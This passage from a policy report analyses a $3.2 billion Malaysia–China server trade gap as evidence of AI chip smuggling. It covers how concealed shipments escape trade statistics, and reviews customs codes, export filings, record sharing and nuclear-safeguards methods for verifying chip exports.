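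Malaysia's government has begun its own checks. In November 2026, the trade ministry was asking customs whether chips brought into the country had left again and, if so, whether legally, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The review also covers chips that were only routed through Malaysia, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

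The government may struggle to answer. Teoh writes that Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips and that its data centers don't have to disclose their end users. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list. Import declarations do name the importer, so the difficulty is presumably that thousands of companies declare goods under the same codes and most of them never buy an advanced chip.

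### How many chips the gap could represent

The two Malaysian seizures of 2026 give a rough price range of about $180,000 (June) to $400,000 (October) per server. The next table applies those prices to the $3.2 billion gap.

| Assumptions | Servers | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 per server, eight chips each | 8,000 | 64,000 |
| $180,000 per server, eight chips each | 17,800 | 142,000 |
| $180,000 per server, four chips each | 17,800 | 71,000 |
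| Half of the gap is something else; $400,000 per server, eight chips each | 4,000 | 32,000 |

The first three rows assume that the whole gap consists of controlled servers. All four rows assume that importers declared honest values and that prices in 2024–25 resembled those of the servers seized in 2026. The price per server affects the estimated number of chips less than it seems to. If the June servers were cheap because they held only four chips each, the estimate is nearly the same as at the higher price.

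#### Epoch AI's estimate from other evidence

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 466,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Half of the evidence for this estimate is about how chips leave legitimate supply chains, and the other half is about their sale inside China.

For the first half, Epoch AI compiled alleged cases from indictments and news reports, involving about 157,000 chips in total. It lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that 25 percent of diverted computing power has been detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

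For the second half, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and, for most of the period, 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, and combined the two halves, giving more weight to the first.

The supply-chain evidence gives a median equivalent to the computing power of about 530,000 H100s, and the market evidence gives about 700,000. These estimates roughly agree, but both have very wide ranges and rely partly on the same reporting.

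If the Malaysian gap represents 64,000 to 142,000 chips, it would be 14 to 30 percent of the 466,000 chips. It would be 30 to 67 percent of the bottom of Epoch AI's range and 6 to 13 percent of the top. Any of these shares is plausible for one major route, so the agreement is weak support for either estimate. A gap implying two million chips would have been more informative, because at least one of the estimates would then have to be wrong.

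The trade figures still provide additional evidence, because the April estimate doesn't use national import and export totals. But the two numbers shouldn't be added together, because they may count some of the same chips. Epoch AI's list includes the 50,000 unaccounted-for chips of Megaspeed, a cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. If those chips went to China, some of them could also be in the trade gap. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

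### Smuggling without a gap

The next table follows several invented shipments, each worth $10 million, through the two countries' server statistics.

| What happens | Malaysia's exports to China | China's imports from Malaysia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled servers leave as "components" and arrive as Malaysian servers | 0 | $10 million | +$10 million |
| Controlled servers leave and arrive as "components" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
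| Controlled servers change planes in Malaysia, and the buyer names Taiwan as the origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Controlled servers leave as servers, and the buyer names Taiwan as the origin | $10 million | 0 | −$10 million |
| Ordinary Malaysian-made servers go to a Hong Kong dealer, who sells them to China | 0 | $10 million | +$10 million |

Four of the shipments involve controlled servers, but only one of those creates the kind of gap Juniewicz found. The lawful shipment in the last row creates the same gap.

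A server comparison would probably miss some real shipments. On 5 June 2026, officers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers described in the paperwork as "computer components". The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that the documents listed Malaysia as a transit destination. In October, officers found 30 servers described as electric components, which customs said were also due to continue to another Asian country that it didn't name.

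If those servers had left as planned, Malaysia's server exports would not have included them. Whether a gap appeared would have depended on how the buyer declared them. If a buyer in China had kept the false description, neither country's server figures would have changed. If the buyer had declared them as servers of Taiwanese origin, China would have counted them as imports from Taiwan.

Customs believes one syndicate was behind five attempts in 2026, according to Fortune. Popular AI values the goods seized in all five at more than 100 million ringgit, or about $25 million, nearly all of it from the June and October shipments. That is less than 1 percent of the gap for 2024–25. But customs may have missed most shipments, and the permit didn't exist for most of 2024–25, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap exaggerates smuggling.

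Other routes avoid Malaysia. *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 74 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips that allegedly reached China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers stopped another 56 servers before they left. Even if the Malaysian and Chinese figures matched perfectly, that would be no evidence against shipments like these.

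### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Malaysia can only divert servers that it has received, so its imports provide another check. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.40 billion for the same month and an increase of 1,390 percent.

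Both outlets credit Taiwan's trade administration, but they seem to have used different series. TrendForce's figure is higher for March 2025 and lower for March 2024, so neither series can be part of the other. The growth rate is therefore uncertain, though imports clearly rose very quickly.

TrendForce also cites a total of $6.45 billion for the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. It calls these goods GPUs, but the numbers come from a social media post about Taiwanese customs data, and no customs code covers only AI GPUs. If the totals are roughly right, Malaysia received $11.3 billion of relevant goods in 16 months. Diverting $3.2 billion would have taken 28 percent of that, so the shipments could have supplied both diversion on this scale and a large data center industry.

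Malaysia was building data centers. Approved investments in them reached 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.25 billion in 2021, according to Teoh. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

By a rough calculation, this capacity could absorb the surge. At $300,000 each, $6.45 billion would buy 21,500 AI servers. If each uses 10 kilowatts and cooling adds a third, they need about 290 megawatts, or a fifth of the capacity. Capacity was smaller in early 2025, so some servers may have waited in storage, but lack of space wouldn't have forced Malaysia to send them to China.

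The timing doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. Tom's Hardware notes that the exports rose sharply in December 2023, just after the United States tightened its chip controls. The tighter controls gave smugglers a stronger reason to use Malaysia, but they also gave Chinese companies that could no longer import the chips a reason to rent them in Malaysian data centers, which US rules generally allowed at the time. Some buyers may also have rushed to import chips before a planned US rule took effect in May 2025.

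Counting the servers in Malaysian data centers would be more informative than extending the trade series. If the servers are there, the exports from Taiwan were not diverted, even if the trade data look suspicious. If a large number are missing, investigators can ask the importers where they went.

### Shipments and serial numbers

C4ADS looked at individual shipments instead of national totals and found 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth $13.4 million. Even if all of them had gone through Malaysia, they would make up 0.4 percent of the $3.2 billion gap.

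The difference comes largely from the method. C4ADS counted only chips that documents or trade data explicitly mentioned, and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. A search for model names misses a server that its exporter called a component. The small total is therefore poor evidence that the national gap has an innocent explanation.

Exporters don't always hide what they send. Using export data, All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of A100 and H100 GPUs to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. Some traders evidently thought that naming a restricted chip carried little risk, or didn't know it was restricted. If many exporters were that open, Malaysia's low figure would need an explanation other than concealment.

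A serial number can connect a machine in China to a particular sale. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a Shanghai data center contained a system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. According to AsiaOne, Gigabyte checked the serial numbers and traced the equipment to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

This is much stronger evidence of diversion than the mirror gap, because it identifies the chips, the first buyer and the place where they ended up. It doesn't depend on honest customs declarations or on how two countries assign codes and origins. But it doesn't show how the system reached Shanghai, which Gigabyte said it did not know. The system could have travelled directly from Malaysia, through Hong Kong or by some other route, so it may or may not be part of China's recorded imports from Malaysia.

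It also accounts for very little of the $3.2 billion gap, which would correspond to about 940 racks of this size at $3.4 million each, the price assumed earlier for a finished rack.

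## What finer or shared customs data could add

Published figures for Malaysia and China combine AI servers with ordinary ones, omit the buyers, and often list goods under the country that made them, even if another country shipped them. Governments could fix some of these problems by creating codes for AI hardware, making more use of export-control numbers, or comparing their declarations one shipment at a time. A trader could still defeat all of these measures by lying about what is in a shipment.

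### A code for AI hardware

In the United States, anyone who wants a new ten-digit line can ask the 484(f) Committee, which brings together the U.S. International Trade Commission (USITC), US customs and the Census Bureau. According to the USITC's *484(f) Committee*, a line should normally cover at least $1 million of trade a year and have at least three importers or exporters in an average month. With only two, each company could subtract its own trade from the published total and learn the other's. AI servers should easily meet both requirements.

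The committee could divide 8471.50 into servers with accelerators and servers without them. In its March 2026 ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection put the GB300 rack in line 8471.50.0150, which also covers ordinary file servers. The committee couldn't settle whether accelerator cards are parts or units, because it can't move goods between subheadings.

The committee can change the units of quantity too. If importers had to report the number of accelerators as well as the number of machines, a GB300 system would count as 72 accelerators whether it arrived as one rack or 18 trays. Analysts would no longer have to guess a price per chip.

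The committee prefers to define a new line by physical characteristics, though it sometimes accepts other criteria, such as unit value. A line for servers worth over $100,000 each would be simple to apply because the value is already on the declaration, but an importer could avoid it by understating the price. A line for machines whose processors share a package with high-bandwidth memory would be harder to evade with a false declaration. But it would include machines with the H20, which fell below the control thresholds, and miss those with the L4, a controlled chip with ordinary graphics memory.

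The time needed to create a code depends on who creates it.

| Method | Time needed | Where the code applies |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential tariff proclamation | One day, for the chip duty of January 2026 | US imports |
| Request to the 484(f) Committee | About three and a half to five and a half months | US imports, exports or both |
| HS amendment | More than five years | Every country that adopts the new edition |

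The import lines the committee approved in autumn 2025 took effect on 1 February 2026, a month late, because of a government shutdown. An applicant whose request fails has to skip the next round before trying again.

In the spring 2026 round, applicants requested lines for goods as varied as grapefruit, lithium isotopes and medical scrubs. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Statistical Reporting Numbers Under Consideration* (2026) includes no request that names heading 84.71, 84.73 or 85.42. The lack of a line for AI servers may therefore be due more to a lack of applicants than to any technical obstacle. Importers could still object to the extra work of counting accelerators, and the committee considers the reporting burden.

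#### Other countries' lines

A new US line would improve only US figures. National tariff codes don't match beyond the sixth digit, so the Korea Customs Service had to publish a table linking US tariff numbers to its own ten-digit codes, as The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Customs Service Releases Correlation Table for 'Reciprocal Tariff Exemption' Item Numbers* reports. The list covered 1,043 US items. India's eight-digit schedule doesn't divide 8471.50.

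Taiwan could add more than any importing country by creating a customs line for AI servers, because it makes so much of the hardware and ships it worldwide. The line would give a monthly total for every declared destination, including countries that publish poor import data. If the United States and Malaysia adopted the same definition, analysts could compare one country's exports with another's recorded imports without ordinary servers in the totals. Some records of the same machine would still not match because of the country-of-origin rule, and the lines would miss servers that exporters declare as components.

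#### The 2028 edition of the HS

The next edition of the HS takes effect on 1 January 2028. It has 299 sets of amendments and 428 new subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. The review behind it ran from July 2019 to June 2025, a year longer than usual because of the pandemic.

The goods with new subheadings include ambulances, vaccines for particular diseases and single-use plastics. Electric toothbrushes also get their own code, 8509.50, an example in the World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*. The WCO's summary mentions no change for computers or chips. Thomson Reuters' *WCO 2028 amendment* (2026) lists the changes to four-digit headings, and none are in chapters 84 or 85. There could still be a small change within 84.71, 84.73 or 85.42, but it would be surprising if both summaries left out a new code for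 AI accelerators.

On the usual five-year cycle, the next edition of the Harmonized System after 2028 would take effect in 2033. The USITC suggests that Americans submit proposals for that review by 1 October 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *ITC Seeks Input on Future Changes to Harmonized System*.

Countries then have to change their own tariff schedules, and many are slow to do so. According to the World Customs Organization (2026), 81 of the 163 parties to the HS Convention had told it by February 2026 that they had implemented the amendments that took effect in January 2022. It lists another 40 as having implemented them later.

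Politics could also block a code for AI chips. Under Article 16 of the HS Convention, an amendment fails if any party objects within six months and doesn't withdraw the objection. China is a party and might object to a code that made US chip controls easier to enforce. The WCO more readily creates codes for goods that an international treaty already covers. The 2028 edition of the HS, for example, divides plastic waste into categories that match the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. An international AI agreement that required states to account for their chips would give a new code a similar justification.

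#### Speed is a poor basis for a code

A code based on processing speed would go out of date quickly. The A100, Nvidia's leading data center chip in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992. A threshold just below that would have covered only top data center hardware at the time, but two years later it would also have covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of 5,285. The 2028 HS edition will arrive eight years after the A100, and its codes are supposed to remain useful for years after that.

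Customs officers would also struggle to check speed. They can't see it, so they would have to trust the model number, which a smuggler can change, or send the board to a laboratory. The narrow US chip tariff of January 2026 has the same weakness, but the president can revise it by proclamation, whereas WCO members would have to wait for a new edition of the Harmonized System.

### Control numbers in US export filings

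The US government already collects export-control numbers, which identify controlled chips and servers better than any customs code. Before controlled goods leave the country, the exporter must report this number through the Automated Export System (AES), along with the licence or licence exception, buyer, value and quantity. An official can therefore search for computers classified under export-control number 4A090 that were sent to Malaysia and see who received them, while outside researchers can only look up the broader customs code 8471.50.

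*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all use these filings for enforcement, but that the government withholds them from the public for commercial and national-security reasons. Federal law exempts the filings from disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest.

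The Census Bureau could use existing data to publish totals by control number without releasing individual filings. This would remove the mismatch between customs codes and control categories, at least for direct US exports. But Nvidia sells so much of this hardware that a monthly figure for one country might effectively reveal its sales there, and companies would probably object. Annual totals for groups of countries would protect companies better but would be too coarse to show when a particular route changed.

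Even complete AES data would miss most of the trade that matters here. Flying a server from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur generates no AES filing, although US rules may require a licence for it, and neither does later sending the server on to Shanghai. Where filings exist, they show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which Avellar and Grunewald point out isn't the same as the number now on the site.

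### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia chip shipment it received, according to Fortune. The narrower rule that followed on 14 July requires a permit to export, tranship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin, but not to import them. US filings usually don't help with the shipments these permits cover.

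The legal basis is section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" clause that applies to goods that are not on the national control list if a trader knows or suspects that someone will misuse them. The trader must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving the goods. When the ministry announced the rule, it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list, which would have made the requirement depend less on what a trader knew.

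The phrase "US origin" could confuse a customs officer. The rule makes sense only if it covers chips under US export-control jurisdiction, wherever they were made, but an officer who filtered declarations by country of origin would find almost none of these chips. A Taiwanese exporter would normally declare a GPU server as Taiwanese, and US customs treats even a rack finished in Mexico as Taiwanese for trade-remedy purposes.

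Permits give Malaysia a list of lawful outbound shipments, with the exporter and destination of each. They also give officers a reason to hold a server that has no permit, but someone has to find the server first. A search of permit applications would not have found the 72 servers that officers seized in June 2026, because the paperwork described them as computer components.

The permit system also doesn't give Malaysia a reliable count of the chips in the country, because that requires data on arrivals as well as departures. Malaysia has asked Washington for a list of importers, but Washington may have only part of it. The customs records for a server shipped directly from Taiwan, for example, are in Taipei and in Malaysia's own files. The US licence requirement of November 2026 for chips sent to Malaysia should give BIS the names of more buyers.

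### Comparing records shipment by shipment

The United States and Canada already share customs records. Since 1990, each has used the other's import records for its statistics on exports to that country. Import records tend to be more complete because duties depend on them. The arrangement also saves exporters work, since a US company normally doesn't have to file an export record for goods that will stay in Canada and don't need a licence.

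The United States and Canada use each other's import records as their own export statistics, which removes the mirror gap but can put the same error in both countries' data. If an importer in Toronto declares an AI server as cables, Canada records an import of cables and the United States publishes an export of cables. The arrangement can also lose information about controlled goods. When a US company sends an H100 server to Toronto without needing a licence, there may be no AES filing with a control number, and the Canadian import declaration doesn't include one. US exporters must still report goods that only pass through Canada on their way elsewhere.

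To trace chips, governments would do better to keep both the exporting and the importing country's records of each shipment and match them. Suppose Taiwan records 20 shipments of servers to Malaysia in one month, each worth $5 million, and Malaysia records the arrival of 19. The totals differ by 5 percent. Nobody would investigate a gap that small, since the pooled totals on the Taiwan–US route differ by 20 percent in a typical month. With matched records, officials could see which shipment Malaysia had not recorded and call the importer.

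Matching would also deal with several innocent causes of mirror gaps. Officials could see that a shipment left on 30 June and arrived on 2 July, or that the exporter classified a board as a unit while the importer classified it as a part. They could also add the country of consignment where a declaration gives only the origin.

To do this, Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and the United States would need at least four things:

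- a shared reference for each shipment, such as the air waybill number, that survives when a company repacks or resells the goods;
- records of free-zone and transit cargo, which trade statistics leave out;
- laws that allow each government to share traders' names and prices;
- an agreement on whether the others may use the records in prosecutions.

The shared reference is a technical problem that officials could start on with a few importers and one code, but the legal problems would take longer to solve. Taiwan has no formal diplomatic relations with the other three and isn't a WCO member, so it would probably have to work through its representative offices. Singapore and Malaysia earn money from trade that moves quickly and discreetly, and their traders might fear that a foreign government would pass their prices to competitors. Exchanging only the records of suspicious shipments seems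 more realistic than exchanging all records.

Even a complete exchange of customs records couldn't expose a false description that the exporter and importer both use. If a Taiwanese exporter and a Malaysian importer both declare an AI server as "computer components", their records match. Adding Singapore's records wouldn't help if they contained the same description. China would also be outside the exchange, so the four governments might have only one record of the final sale in a diversion case.

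To check a customs declaration, officials need evidence that doesn't come from the traders. They could open the crate, X-ray it or compare its contents with the factory's packing record. Serial numbers can also provide independent evidence if the factory keeps the list.

### What nuclear inspectors do with trade data

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, collects trade information on individual shipments. Every quarter, states that have adopted its Additional Protocol, an agreement based on a 1997 model, report the quantity, date and intended place of use for each export of specified nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the delivery.

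This is a mirror comparison with far better data than UN Comtrade offers. The reports use a technical list written for nuclear inspectors, so they leave out, for example, an ordinary pump that shares a customs code with a nuclear one.

The IAEA also looks beyond these reports for purchases that don't fit a state's declared activities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which supports this work, has developed methods for linking nuclear goods to customs codes and searching trade databases for them. Some goods match a code closely, such as heavy water (HS 2845.10) and machinery that separates isotopes (8401.20). The link is looser for goods such as carbon fibre, because they have a few nuclear uses and many civilian ones.

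Loose links and simple mistakes both produce false leads. If a clerk enters 8401.20 for the wrong machine, a country can appear to have bought enrichment equipment. The IAEA keeps its safeguards information confidential, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its trade leads are false. A hypothetical example shows why that share could be high even with a fairly good test.

Suppose analysts screen 1,000 trade routes, of which five involve secret purchases. Their test flags 90 percent of the guilty routes and 10 percent of the innocent ones:

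- guilty routes flagged: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5;
- innocent routes flagged: 995 × 0.1 = 99.5.

Only about 4 percent of the flagged routes are guilty. Suppose the analysts then look for separate evidence, such as a manufacturer's report of a suspicious inquiry, and find it for half of the guilty routes and 2 percent of the innocent ones. On average, that leaves 2.25 guilty routes and 1.99 innocent ones, so about 53 percent of the remaining routes are guilty. However, this step also removes half of the guilty routes that the test had found.

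The calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent. A newspaper report based on the same trade figures would add nothing.

#### Accounting for what should be there

Nuclear inspectors also use a balance that would suit AI chips:

Unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a country without chip factories declares 10,000 accelerators when it joins an AI agreement. Over the next year, its partners record exporting another 5,000 to it. It re-exports 2,000 and scraps 500. It should then have 12,500, so if inspectors count 12,000, they need an explanation for the other 500.

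The balance would be simple to calculate if customs declarations gave the number of accelerators. If the number is instead estimated from dollar values, a 10 percent error in the assumed price per chip would change the estimate of additions by about 500 chips, enough to create or hide the whole shortfall. The country's opening declaration also has to be complete, because the calculation would miss any chips it already had and concealed.

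Chips are in some ways harder to track than nuclear goods. Companies buy them in large numbers for ordinary business, and a buyer can resell a single server without special equipment. Inspectors can also measure the radiation that uranium gives off, but a GPU in a crate has no comparable signature.

### Customs records in proposals for AI verification

Recent proposals for verifying chip exports and AI agreements make little use of customs records and hardly any use of trade statistics. Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that they consider feasible within about a year. None involves comparing national trade figures. The method closest to customs data is a check of export documents, which they rate "low" for effectiveness.

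In that check, an auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows the paperwork from the manufacturer to the data center. The auditor compares the licence and AES filing with the invoice and purchase order, then checks those against the airline's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. Following every chip is impractical because there are so many resellers. Documents can be false, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

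They rate three methods for checking a chip's location as highly effective: on-site inspections, short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips, and measurements of how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server. Physical inspection has weaknesses, though. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with false serial-number stickers after sending the real servers to China.

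The low rating for documents seems fair when they are the only method used. But the response-time test reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when customs officers see them. If a customs record showed that 800 chips reached Malaysia in March, and none had responded to a server by June, an auditor would know which importer to visit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two, by Scher and colleagues (2025) and Wasil and colleagues (2024), include measures to detect illegal chip trade. Koopmanschap and Barten credit *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, July 2025) with production tracking, a location registry and reports on computing use, but not with measures to detect illegal trade. All three of the measures it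 includes could in principle draw on customs records.

The preference for tracking production is understandable because TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so inspectors at a few factories could count them before any trader could describe them falsely. Customs data are more useful for chips that left the factory before an agreement began. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Governments could put names to some of those chips by searching import declarations.

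Published totals could also help find data centers that are too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. At $25,000 each, 1,000 H100s cost $25 million. A correctly declared purchase that large would be obvious in a country that normally imports $5 million of servers a month, but it would be less than 0.2 percent of what the United States imported from Taiwan under the three AI-related codes in July 2025. Trade data are therefore best at revealing small clusters in countries that buy little computing hardware, as long as the exporter or the importer declares the machines truthfully.
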